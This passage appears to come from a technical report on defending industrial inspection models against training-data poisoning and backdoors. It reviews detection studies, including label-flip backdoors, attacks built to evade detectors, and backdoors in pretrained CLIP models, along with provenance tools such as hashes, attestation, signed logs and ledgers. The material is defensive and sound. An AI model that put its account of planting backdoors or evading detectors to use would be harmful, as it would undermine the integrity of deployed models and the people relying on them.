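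The source of the embeddings matters as much. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this using FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. The attacker first trains models on images that contain the trigger, then searches for wrong labels that push a model trained on clean images along the same training path. Changing 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 made the resulting model classify 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the picture. No training image contained the pattern, so inspecting the images could not have revealed it.

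In a version of the attack that labelled dogs as cats, the neighbour check scored an AUC of 0.546 with embeddings from the poisoned model, barely better than guessing. The model had learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats. With embeddings from DINOv2, which was not trained on the labels, the same check scored 0.967. As a control, the researchers trained the victim's network on the correct labels, and the check scored 0.995 with its embeddings.

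Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the model. Besides Confident Learning and the neighbour check, they tried a prototype check, which compares each image's embedding with the average embedding of every class and flags the image if another class matches better than its own. The table also includes SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's creators recommended, which is a stronger relative of the spectral method described below. SPECTRE used the poisoned model's features, while the other three used DINOv2 features.

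| Defence | Images deleted (truck / dog) | Accuracy after retraining (truck / dog) | Attack success (truck / dog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 89.5% / 89.3% | 99.7% / 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 / 10,000 | 90.9% / 89.1% | 1.0% / 51.3% |
| Confident Learning | 2,981 / 2,728 | 91.5% / 90.6% | 51.3% / 67.3% |
| Neighbour check | 2,981 / 2,728 | 92.0% / 90.5% | 8.6% / 53.6% |
| Prototype check | 2,981 / 2,728 | 92.2% / 91.9% | 0.2% / 24.3% |

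SPECTRE deleted a fifth of the training examples in every class. A plant with 50 images of one type of crack would lose ten of them each time it ran the defence, whether or not any were poisoned.

On the dog attack, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUC than the prototype check (0.959 against 0.951), but after retraining, the attack succeeded more than twice as often with Confident Learning as with the prototype check. AUC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, but the plant deletes only those at the top. A buyer comparing products should therefore ask how well the attack still works after retraining.

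The prototype check stopped outperforming the cruder neighbour check when the attacker knew about it. It found 1.4% of the flips chosen to pass it, while the neighbour check found 58.5%. Even so, using the check the attacker hadn't prepared for did little to protect the retrained model. Attack success on dogs ended between 14% and 24% whichever check the attacker had prepared for and whichever the defender used, only four or five points lower than with no deletion. Most of the reduction therefore came from the limits the attacker accepted to stay hidden.

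It's unclear how much of this carries over to inspection. DINOv2 already represents everyday things like dogs and trucks well enough to classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly just by finding similar ones. Dey and Islam warn that the useful neighbourhoods may not form for industrial images, and they didn't test any. Khan and Krawczyk's defect detector is somewhat encouraging, since it used DINOv2 to find most defects in clean images. But it compared small squares of the image, and a single embedding of the whole housing could easily average out a hairline crack.

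### Looking for poison inside the trained model

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, look for traces of the trigger in a model trained on the suspect data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* is based on the idea that a poisoned model labels a clean housing "good" because it looks good, but labels a cracked one with a blue dot "good" because of the dot. The model's internal values, or activations, should therefore differ between the two housings even though the label is the same.

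The plant trains the model, collects the values from an inner layer for every image with a given label, and condenses them to about ten numbers per image. K-means then divides the images into two groups. If one group is much smaller, the plant treats it as possible poison. The method needs a cut-off because k-means always produces two groups, even from a clean class.

Spectral signatures use the same inner values but look for a direction instead of a group. For each class, the program subtracts the average, finds the direction *v* in which the values vary most, and scores each image by

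s = ( (a − ā) · v )²

where *a* holds the image's values and *ā* is the class average. The plant deletes the highest scores, on the assumption that the trigger causes the largest variation in the class. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reported that retraining after this step brought the error rate on images with the trigger to within 1% of a clean model's.

Both methods proved less dependable in later tests. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a single-pixel trigger may not separate the groups at all. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering rated many sets of clean images as more suspicious than sets containing backdoored ones.

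Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, added a small white square to some training images and relabelled them. On chest X-rays, activation clustering detected at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, it detected none in five runs, and spectral signatures had an AUC of 0.545. The backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

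The relabelled images had doubled the size of the target class, so half of it was poison. Clustering probably flagged nothing because Tamang's cut-off ignored any group larger than 35% of its class. Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but a possible reason is that its formula squares each image's distance from the class average. When half a class is poison, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned images, so their distances from it differ only in sign, and squaring removes the sign.

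On the housing line, the opposite problem is more likely. Six poisoned images among 986 labelled "good" are only 0.6% of the class, and k-means will split the class along the largest difference, which could be between two mould cavities or between images taken before and after a lamp change. The direction of greatest variation may also have a harmless cause. Tamang saw a similar problem on clean data, where two of five CIFAR-10 runs flagged about 3% of the images for no known reason.

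### Tests with unequal classes

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested poisoning attacks on training data in which one class is much larger than the others. They put a trigger on images from the small classes and relabelled them as the large class, much as an attacker would change "defective" to "good". The imbalance itself made the attack more effective. In one test on handwritten digits, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with only 0.3% of the images poisoned.

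Detection also got worse as the class imbalance grew. Activation clustering caught 62% of the poisoned examples when the large class of digits was twice the size of the small ones, but 0.1% when it was 200 times their size. The housing line has 980 good parts for every 20 defective ones, a ratio of 49 to one.

Lin and colleagues' own method tests each image separately. It adds random noise to the image and measures how far the model's class probabilities move:

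ΔP = average over noise of ‖ p(x) − p(x + noise) ‖∞

Here *p* is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars give the largest change in any of them. Attackers make triggers robust so that they still work in bad light or on a blurry camera. Noise therefore hardly changes the model's output on a poisoned image, so the method flags images whose outputs are unusually steady. A set of about 100 images known to be clean determines what counts as unusual.

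| Detector, simple patch trigger on CIFAR-10 | Poison caught at 2:1 | False alarms at 2:1 | Poison caught at 100:1 | False alarms at 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 5.3% |
| Activation clustering | 56.1% | 16.1% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| RPP | 96.7% | 3.2% | 100% | 9.2% |

Across ten types of attack at 100 to one, RPP caught between 52% and 100% of the poisoned examples. In theory, its false alarm rate should stay below about 6% with these settings, but the measured rates on CIFAR-10 reached nearly 30%. One possible reason is that the model had trained on the images being inspected, which could make its answers on clean images steadier than its answers on the reference set.

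A false alarm rate of 9.2% would be too high to use on the live line. In a training batch of 1,000 images, though, it means a person has to check about 90, which takes eight minutes. The method only detects triggers, so it would miss six cracked housings with false labels and no trigger.

### Tracing a wrong decision back to its cause

Influence estimates start from a known mistake. Suppose a customer returns a cracked housing that the model accepted. For each training image *z*, the plant estimates how the model's loss on the returned part would change if *z* had not been in the training set:

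change ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(returned part)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The two gradients describe how the loss on each image changes with the model's weights, *n* is the number of training images, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. The images whose removal would lower the loss most are the ones to inspect first. This method avoids retraining the model once for each image, but it usually needs further approximations because *H* is very large for a neural network.

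The estimate holds if the model's weights minimize the loss and removing one image would shift them only slightly. It can fail when the poison is redundant. If 60 near-identical poisoned images teach the model to accept the same crack, deleting any one leaves 59, so each looks almost harmless. Influence estimation also can't start until somebody notices a mistake, and a backdoor causes no mistakes until its trigger appears.

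### Pretrained vision models

Many plants start from a general-purpose vision model and adapt it to their own parts, so they inherit any poison in training data they have never seen. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied CLIP, a family of models that learn from pictures and their captions. Poisoning 0.01% of the training pairs, or 300 pairs in a set of three million, is enough for an almost perfect attack.

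Huang and colleagues found that existing poison detectors failed on CLIP, but traditional outlier detection worked. Poisoned pairs had far fewer close neighbours in the model's internal space than clean ones, so a detector that compared local densities found them easily. They also found an apparently unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public dataset, and in a popular OpenCLIP model trained on it. A plant can therefore download a model with a backdoor even when there is no attacker.

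That check requires the training pairs, so a plant that has only the finished model can't run it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that some backdoors survive further training, so adapting the model to housings may not remove them. An attacker may also have edited the weights directly, so the survey recommends keeping records of where a model file came from, which the next section covers.

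Two methods work on the finished model. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) checks each incoming image by grouping the embeddings that a pretrained encoder produces for it. One group means a clean image, and more than one suggests a trigger. The method needs no extra data or training. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) examines an object detector before deployment, using the many overlapping boxes the detector proposes before it merges them. The buyer needs those raw boxes, a few clean images and a count of how often each kind of object appeared in the training data, but not the model's weights. A plant buying a steel inspection model could ask for that count in the contract.

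The best label check in Dey and Islam's study also depends on a pretrained model, DINOv2. If someone had poisoned that model, the poisoning could affect the check.

### Removing a backdoor after training

Trigger search looks for the smallest change that turns every image into a chosen class. Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, adjusts a pattern *q* and a mask *m*, which sets how much of the pattern covers each pixel:

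min over m, q of L( f( (1 − m)·x + m·q ), t ) + λ·|m|

The first term rewards patterns that make the model predict *t* on every image, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps the mask small. The plant repeats the search for each class. If a tiny patch is enough for one class but every other class requires a large one, the tiny patch is probably a trigger. The plant can then put it on correctly labelled images and train the model to ignore it.

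The trigger search is harder to use on an inspection model with two classes, because there are too few normal classes to compare with. A small patch that covers a crack makes a housing look good, so the search can find a "trigger" in a model that wasn't poisoned. It can also miss triggers that aren't small. The wave pattern in Dey and Islam's test changed 951 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture, by at most 6 brightness levels.

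Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because some of them may activate only when a backdoor's trigger appears. Fine-tuning, a round of training on clean data, then restores the lost accuracy. But neurons that respond only to a rare crack are also inactive on nearly every clean image. If the clean set has no example of that crack, pruning may remove the model's ability to detect it. The usual accuracy test won't reveal this loss, so any test after pruning needs its own examples of rare defects.

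A defence can also keep the backdoored model and hide the trigger from it. The robot-arm study filters out suspicious objects in areas of the camera view that the task doesn't need, and leaves the parts the robot is handling untouched. This would remove a blue dot in the corner of a housing image, but not a mark next to the crack.

Retraining on a clean set is the most thorough remedy, provided the plant starts from weights it trusts rather than the suspect model. In the truck attack, deleting the flagged images and retraining restored accuracy to 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a model trained without false labels. Checking the labels with a frozen encoder added only about 8% to the time of one training run. SPECTRE needed two full runs because it has to train the poisoned model before inspecting it.

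It is hard to be sure that the set is clean, particularly for defects, where a few false labels matter most. A plant that keeps defective reference parts in a locked cabinet can photograph them again and have two people label them independently. Twenty cracked housings are too few to train a model from scratch, but enough to check whether the new model still rejects cracks.

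## What provenance records can prove

After retraining on clean images, a plant still has to make sure that the line computer is running the new model and that nobody changed the images on their way to the training server. Provenance records can show that a file hasn't changed since it was stored and whose account stored it, but not that an image's label is correct.

### The graph behind one model

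Provenance records form a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. In PROV, a vocabulary published by the web standards body W3C, a point can be an entity (such as an image or a model file), an activity (such as labelling or training) or an agent (the person, device or program responsible). Arrows lead from each result back to whatever produced it. The graph for version 14 of the housing line's inspection model might contain these steps:

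| Activity | What goes in | Responsible agent | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Housing 81,204 | Camera 2 and its firmware | Image |
| Measure | The moulding cycle for that housing | Machine sensors and controller | Temperature and pressure readings |
| Combine | Image and readings | Gateway | Stored record |
| Label | Stored record | An inspector, or model version 13 | "Good" or "defective" |
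| Select | Thousands of labelled records | Engineer's script | Dataset 14 |
| Train | Dataset 14, pretrained weights, code, settings | Engineer and training server | Weights 14 |
| Approve | Weights 14, reference images | Quality manager | Test report and approval |
| Deploy | Weights 14, approval | Deployment program | Copy on the line computer |

An investigator can use provenance records to trace a wrong verdict back to the training images, or to trace forward from a faulty camera to every model that used its pictures.

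The arrows never form a loop, because nothing can descend from itself. Model 13 labels some of the images that train model 14, but the two versions are separate points. A plant that recorded only "the inspection model" couldn't tell the versions apart, so it would have no evidence that one version's mistakes had become the next version's training labels.

A provenance graph can also look complete when it isn't. If an engineer adds a folder of images by hand, the training script may not record it. The program that performs each step should write the record, because people filling in a form afterwards will forget things.

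### Four different claims

Suppose a stored record gives a cavity pressure of 400 bar. An engineer would need different evidence to check each of four things: whether anybody has changed the number since the gateway stored it, whether it came from the right sensor, whether that sensor was running the right software, and whether the pressure was in fact 400 bar.

A cryptographic hash can show that data are unchanged. SHA-256, a common algorithm, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The gateway calculates the hash when an image arrives, and the training program calculates it again weeks later. If a single pixel has changed by one grey level, the two hashes will not match. A day's hashes for 43,200 images take up 1.4 megabytes.

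The plant has to keep the hashes where an attacker can't write, because an intruder who can replace both an image and its hash leaves no mismatch. Hashing each file separately won't reveal that someone has deleted every image of a certain crack, so the plant should also hash the complete list of files and labels. Harmless changes cause mismatches too. Converting the images to another format changes every hash, so the engineer who does it has to add the conversion to the graph as a new activity.

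A digital signature connects data to a device or person. A camera, for example, can hold a private key and use it to sign the hash of each image. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one. In the 2021 book edited by Soldatos and Kyriazis, the chapter on blockchains concludes only that the signer is "likely" to be the device associated with the key. An intruder may have copied the key, or may control the camera and make it sign whatever they like.

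A signature also remains valid when reused, so an attacker at the gateway can resend an old picture of a good housing with its genuine signature. To prevent this, the camera can sign a counter value together with each image, and the receiver can reject any value it has already received.

Attestation provides evidence about the software on a device. It often relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that keeps its keys out of reach of other software. When the device starts, it hashes each program before running it and passes the hash *h* to the chip, which updates a register *R*:

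R_new = H( R_old ‖ h )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can't set the register directly, so its final value depends on which programs loaded and in what order.

In the same 2021 book, Veliou and colleagues describe how another computer checks the device remotely. That computer sends a challenge, normally containing a new random number so that the device can't reuse an old answer. The chip signs the register values with an attestation key that a separate authority has certified. The other computer verifies the signature and compares the values with those for approved software.

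This check covers programs only as they load, so it can miss an attacker who takes over a program that is already running. Control-flow attestation looks for such attacks by measuring how the program behaves. Property-based attestation is more flexible because it checks only selected properties of the device. Veliou and colleagues consider it the best fit for factories.

None of this proves that the pressure really was 400 bar. If someone warms a temperature probe with a heat gun, an approved sensor running approved software signs the false temperature and every check passes. A dying battery can also cause a false reading that passes every check, without an attacker. Veliou and colleagues go too far when they write that attestation can "guarantee the trustworthiness of data streams", because attestation covers only what happens to a reading after the sensor produces it. To test the reading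 itself, the plant needs another measurement, such as the weight of the housing.

The table shows what a plant could learn about the attacks described earlier if every device signed its data and every check worked.

| Attack | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Sticker on the part, or a moved lamp | Nothing unusual |
| Swapped camera | A missing signature or an unknown key |
| Altered camera firmware | Failed attestation |
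| Image changed at the gateway | A signature that doesn't match the image |
| Old image sent again | A repeated counter |
| Label changed directly in the database | A hash that doesn't match |
| Label changed through an inspector's account | A valid signature from that account |
| Model file swapped on the line computer | A hash that doesn't match |
| Backdoor in a bought-in model | The supplier's valid signature |

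A signed label does at least identify an account to investigate, which may deter an inspector who would otherwise be anonymous.

### Signing everything that goes into a model

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, applied hashes and signatures to the whole route from dataset to prediction. The three Microsoft researchers adapted a system for authenticating news images and video, and called their version VAMP. It uses manifests, which are signed files that each describe a dataset, program or model and contain its hash. The process has five steps:

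1. The dataset's creator hashes the data and labels, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs it.
2. The same happens for the training software, including any packages and containers.
3. Before training, the engineer checks every signature and recalculates every hash. Training starts only if they all match.
4. The engineer creates a manifest for the finished model, with pointers to the manifests of its datasets and of any pretrained model it started from.
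5. Whoever uses the model checks its manifest before making predictions, and can also check the incoming data if somebody has signed them.

The pointers form the provenance graph. A manifest can be inside the file it describes or in a separate file beside it, so a dataset called training.csv can keep its format and have a manifest called training.csv.man.

VAMP can also check data during training. Neural networks usually learn from small groups of examples called minibatches, and VAMP stores a hash for each group. Engineers often try several group sizes, and each size needs its own hashes. For 50,000 images, groups of 32, 64 and 128 require about 2,700 hashes in total, which is easy to manage. But the hashes only match if the same images stay together, and many training programs reshuffle them on every pass. Hashing each image separately avoids this problem.

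Unlike a statistical poison detector, a hash check almost never raises a false alarm or misses a change, but it detects only changes made after somebody signed the data. If an inspector labels six cracked housings "good" before the creator signs the dataset, the manifest will be valid and the false labels will reach the model. Stokes and colleagues conclude that VAMP mitigates "one class of data poisoning attacks", those in which the publisher can sign the data.

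Stokes and colleagues also assume that VAMP's service, tools, ledger, certificate authorities and hash algorithms are secure, as well as the operating system of every computer it runs on. These are strong assumptions for a plant where an intruder may already have access. Someone who controls the training server could train on different data and sign the resulting model with the server's key. Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service but report no experiment with poisoned data.

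### STAR's ledger

STAR stored its provenance records on a blockchain, a ledger copied across several computers. The computers add entries in blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry invalidates every later block. STAR used Hyperledger Fabric, open-source software for permissioned blockchains, which only approved members can join, unlike public ones such as Bitcoin, which are open to anyone.

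The images and readings themselves stayed in ordinary databases. According to Soldatos and Kyriazis' book, blockchains are slower than databases, are poorly suited to large volumes of data and frequent changes, and can't undo a transaction. The ledger instead held descriptions of the data and of the programs that processed them. These were the main entries, with examples from the housing line:

| Entry | What it describes | Example |
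|---|---|---|
| Data source | A device, the kind of data it produces and how to connect to it | Cavity pressure sensor on press 3 |
| Observation | Data from a source, with a time and, for mobile sources, a location | 400 bar at 14:03:22 |
| Analytics processor | One step that prepares, stores or analyses data, with a link to its code | Inspection model 14 |
| Workflow | Which processors run on which sources | Crop the image, score it, store the score |

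The ledger could hold measured values as well as metadata, because an observation can contain the value itself. A model's output also counts as an observation, so an investigator could trace a defect score to the workflow, model and camera that produced it.

*Reference Architecture for AI-Based Industry 5.0 Applications*, a 2024 chapter by Soldatos and colleagues, describes how a plant would check its data against a blockchain ledger. A program retrieves a critical measurement or analysis result from the ledger and compares it with the copy in the plant's database. A mismatch suggests that somebody has altered the database since the ledger entry was made. The ledger can also hold statistical summaries of a training set, which help trace poisoning.

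A Fabric network is most useful when its members, called organisations, are independent. In STAR's 2021 design, the organisations were modules of the same platform, such as the monitoring system and the configuration manager. If one IT department runs them all, a single administrator may be able to change every copy of the records.

The modules also reached the ledger through a shared back-end application. Soldatos and his co-authors acknowledged that direct access would suit a decentralised system better, but it would have required developers with much more blockchain expertise. An intruder who controls the back end could submit false entries, and every copy of the ledger would then contain them.

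### How fast the ledger has to be

The 2021 design required several hundred entries a second, and its designers expected a permissioned blockchain to handle a few thousand. They ruled out public blockchains as too slow, citing ten minutes per block for Bitcoin and about 15 seconds for Ethereum. Those figures measure the time between blocks, each of which can hold many entries, but Bitcoin does process only a handful of entries a second.

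With one entry each for the image, the readings and the verdict, the housing line would produce 1.5 entries a second, far fewer than several hundred. Even 100 such lines would produce only 150. But twenty sensors sampled 1,000 times a second produce 20,000 raw values a second on a single machine, which is more than the ledger could take.

A plant can reduce the load further by hashing an hour's records together and putting only that hash on the ledger. One entry then covers 1,800 housings. But an intruder has up to an hour to change a record before the hash goes on the ledger.

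The 2021 book leaves performance tests to future work, and the 2024 chapter gives no throughput figures. CORDIS's *Safe and Trusted Human Centric Artificial Intelligence in Future Manufacturing Lines*, the project's official list of results, describes the final version of the ledger as a prototype. The best evidence on speed therefore comes from outside STAR. *An In-Depth Investigation of the Performance Characteristics of Hyperledger Fabric* (2021) draws on more than 1,500 test networks. Delays were consistently short, and performance was good even in supply chain networks that spanned continents. But maximum throughput varied with the hardware, database, network size and privacy settings, so a plant would have to test its own configuration.

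### Blockchain or signed log

A plant can get much of the same protection from a signed append-only log, which is an ordinary file or database that accepts new entries but no changes. Each entry *e* is hashed together with the hash of everything before it:

hₙ = H( hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ )

If someone alters entry 500, every hash from 500 onwards changes. But the log's owner can recalculate all the hashes and sign the new version. To guard against this, the plant can send the latest hash to a customer or an auditor every evening. The hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about production, but if the plant later rewrites anything logged before that evening, the recipient can prove it.

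The case for a blockchain is strongest when several companies write to the same record and have reasons to distrust one another. Hafez, Ouda and colleagues (2026), in *BladeChain*, describe a Fabric network for aircraft engine blades. Its members are the manufacturer, the airline, the maintenance company and the regulator. The inspection files stay off the blockchain, which stores their SHA-256 hashes along with the name and version of the AI model that looked for defects. If a blade fails in flight, any of the three companies might want to change an old inspection result, and none would want another to own the only copy. (A name and version number wouldn't reveal that someone had swapped the model file, so a plant copying this design should also record the file's hash.)

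A blockchain can also enforce rules before it accepts an entry, such as requiring both a car-parts plant and its resin supplier to sign each delivery record. *Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets* (2020) argues that blockchains suit such cases because they remove the need for a middleman. Stokes and colleagues add that a ledger preserves the order of publication. The date on a signature alone comes from the signer's clock, which the signer can set wrongly. A trusted timestamping service also solves that problem.

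However, Capocasale and colleagues (2023) point out that only decentralised blockchains have properties such as immutability, so a blockchain run by a single owner is only a complicated database. Sharing records can also reveal production volumes or defect rates to competitors, and the privacy settings that prevent this can reduce throughput. A permanent record of which inspector labelled which image may also conflict with data protection law, so inspectors' names should stay in an ordinary database.

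Few industrial blockchain projects seem to get past the pilot stage. Fraunhofer IML's *TRUSTyFOOD* counted about 320 blockchain projects in farming and food, where many companies have to trust one another's records, and found that only a few were moving into full operation. Pilots end for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the technology failed, but a plant should be wary of depending on a blockchain.

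Another EU manufacturing project, i4Q, made a different choice from STAR. EFFRA's *i4Q Blockchain Traceability of Data (i4QBC)* describes data flowing directly to the blockchain, which serves as the "single point of truth". According to i4Q's *Blockchain Traceability of Data*, the project chose Hyperledger Orion, a database with some of a blockchain's safeguards, including signed transactions and evidence of tampering. Orion is closer to the signed log than to BladeChain's four-party network.

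For a plant that wants to protect its own training data, a signed log with a daily hash sent outside the company is probably enough. It is cheaper than a blockchain, and the plant's database staff can run it. A blockchain is worth considering when suppliers and customers also write to the record and can't agree on who should keep it. Even then, its members can agree only on what somebody submitted. If the maintenance company reports a cracked blade as sound, the false result will be on all four members' copies.

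### Signed models and lists of ingredients

Since the STAR designs, much of the practical work has moved to tools for signing models. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software. The program hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signer can use a private key, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that links signatures to an online identity and records them in a public log. A plant that doesn't want its model releases in a public log can sign with its own key.

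The check is simple enough for a line computer to run each time it loads a model. It would have caught a model altered in one of the exposed registries that Trend Micro found, unless the attacker also had the signing key. It would not catch a backdoor already in the model when the supplier signed it.

A machine learning bill of materials lists what went into a model, including its datasets, pretrained model and software. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now also cover models and datasets. *Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain* (2024) proposes a similar list for datasets, with the metadata stored in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). The paper describes plans to combine this list with software lists to cover whole AI systems.

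These lists are most useful when a component turns out to be bad. For example, after Huang and colleagues found a backdoor in a popular OpenCLIP model, a plant with complete lists could have searched them for every inspection model built on it. But a list contains only what the supplier chose to declare, so a supplier who trained on an extra dataset can leave it out and still sign the list.

Lifecycle attestation is meant to close this gap by collecting evidence during the work. In *Atlas* (2025), Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller combine signed records of each step with a transparency log and trusted hardware that can attest to which software ran the training. A buyer can then check that an approved program trained the model on a dataset with a particular hash, without seeing the dataset. The supplier still has to train the model on suitable hardware, and the labels may still be wrong.

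In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI data security. It recommends checking data with hashes, signing approved changes and tracking provenance in a signed, append-only ledger. A plant can do all of this without a blockchain. The agencies also recommend signatures designed to resist quantum computers, which is relevant to any plant buying machines it expects to use for decades.

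### Machines that cannot sign their data

For an older machine that can't sign its own readings, the usual solution is to add a small computer that reads and signs its output. *A Case Study for Blockchain in Manufacturing* (2018) describes a software version of this in a prototype called FabRec. Adaptors record significant events from each machine on a blockchain, and potential customers can use these records to check a manufacturer's history.

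The adaptor's signature proves only what data reached the adaptor. Anyone who can alter the signal on the cable between the machine and the adaptor can get a valid signature on a false reading. The adaptor should therefore be as close to the machine as possible, ideally in the same locked cabinet, and shouldn't receive the data through the plant network. The adaptor can also have its own TPM, so that the plant can attest its software even though it can't attest the machine's.

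One gateway that signs for 20 machines is cheaper than 20 adaptors, but an intruder who takes it over can forge readings from all 20. A plant could give separate adaptors to the few sensors that matter most, such as cavity pressure sensors, and let the gateway sign for the others. Each record should show whether the sensor, an adaptor or the gateway signed it. Otherwise, an engineer who sees a valid signature two years later may assume it came from the sensor.

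Machines also outlast the certificates for their signing keys. A certificate may last only a few years, while a moulding press can run for 20 or more. If the line rejects every reading with an expired certificate, a forgotten renewal will stop production, just as an attack could. The plant needs a schedule for replacing keys and must keep the old public keys to check signatures on old training data.

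## Using provenance to trace poisoned data

Poisoned data often enters through one camera, account or supplier. Provenance records show where each image and label came from, so a plant can use them to look for a bad source even when no single image looks suspicious.

### Statistics sealed in the ledger

Soldatos and Kyriazis' book proposes using the statistical summaries in STAR's ledger to detect poisoning. Before training, a security program compares these "sealed" statistics, such as the number of defects, with those of the training data.

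Suppose the plant seals a dataset of 10,000 images with 200 defects, and an intruder then relabels 60 of the defects as good. The program now counts 140 defects. Because it is recounting the same images, even one missing defect proves that something has changed. A plant that knew only its usual defect rate would have to allow for chance variation.

A more careful intruder also relabels 60 good housings as defective. The count is 200 again, but 120 labels have changed, so the hash of the label list no longer matches the one in the ledger.

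The hash would also have revealed the cruder attack. Sealing the statistics is still useful, because converting the images to another format changes every image hash but not the number of defects.

A single hash for the whole dataset doesn't show which record changed. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of label flipping in sound recognition, proposes a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. Only that last hash needs to go on the ledger. If the plant keeps the rest of the tree in ordinary storage, it can follow the mismatched hashes down the tree and find one altered record among 10,000 in about 14 steps.

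However, if an inspector marks the 60 cracked housings "good" before the plant seals the count, the sealed count will be 140 and both checks will always pass.

### Testing one source at a time

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed a method that can find poisoned data that was present from the start. It needs a set of verified examples. The plant groups the remaining data by source, such as a device, a firmware version or a user account. For each group, it trains one model on all the data and another without that group. If the model without the group does better on the verified examples, the plant discards the whole group.

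The method can catch some attacks that pass every signature check, such as aiming a heat gun at a temperature probe. The signature identifies the probe, so the plant can test whether that probe's data make the model worse.

Grouping helps because the effect of a single record is too small to measure. Suppose the trusted set has 2,000 images and the model classifies 96% of them correctly. The standard error of that figure is

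√(0.96 × 0.04 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0044

or 0.44 percentage points, which is about nine images. Leaving out one poisoned record might change the verdict on a single image, or 0.05 points. Training the same network again from a different random start could easily change more verdicts than that.

Leaving out a poisoned camera's images may visibly improve a model's accuracy. Suppose the plant has eight lines, each with a camera that supplied 1,250 of the 10,000 training images. The models trained with and without camera 2 disagree on 60 of the 2,000 trusted images. The model without it is right on 50 of those and the other model on 10, a lead of 40 images, or 2 percentage points. Because both models see the same trusted images, only the disagreements affect the comparison. The standard error of the difference is √60, or about 8 images, so a lead of 40 is very unlikely to be chance.

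Grouping also saves time. If each training run takes two hours, testing eight cameras takes about 18 hours, while testing 10,000 records separately would take more than two years.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for inspection, though. If 2% of the trusted images show defects, the set contains only 40 images of defects. If false labels from one camera make the model miss ten more of them, accuracy falls by 0.5 points, barely more than the standard error, but the share of defects caught falls by 25 points. Baracaldo and colleagues allow any performance measure, so a plant should use the share of defects caught and add more images of defects to the trusted set.

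Even then, the test will usually miss a backdoor, because the trusted images are unlikely to contain the trigger.

### Experiments with compromised devices

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices that supplied training data to a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two classes. The poisoned records had flipped labels and altered values. For comparison, they used a version of Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), an earlier method that tests records individually. The table shows average accuracy when each device supplied 50 records. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

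| Devices compromised | All poison removed | No defence | Testing by device | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

Testing by device usually helped, but with 10% of the devices compromised it did worse than using no defence. Each false alarm discards all the data from an uncompromised device, which can do more harm than a small amount of poisoned data. The good result with 50% of the devices compromised is hard to explain, since in another test, with 100 records per device, the method stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

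The trusted set also has to be large enough. In a test with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, the method needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence. With 280, it removed nearly all the poisoned data.

A follow-up paper by the same group, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, adds a step to reduce false alarms. The step measures how much accuracy normally changes when a group of trusted records is left out, and flags a source only if removing it improves accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. With this step and 300 trusted records, the method improved the model even when 70% of the devices were compromised. The threshold is still low, because about 16% of honest sources will exceed it if the changes follow a normal distribution.

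Detection was easier in these tests than it would be in a factory, because the compromised devices sent only poisoned data. A real attacker might falsify only 60 of a camera's 1,250 images. The experiments also used small datasets and simple classifiers, so they are better evidence for the principle than for how well it would work with a modern inspection model.

### Working without trusted data

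If the plant has no trusted set, it can split each source's data in two, train on one half and evaluate on the other. It would then be testing a poisoned source partly on that source's own records, so Baracaldo and colleagues also remove a source's records from the evaluation half while testing that source.

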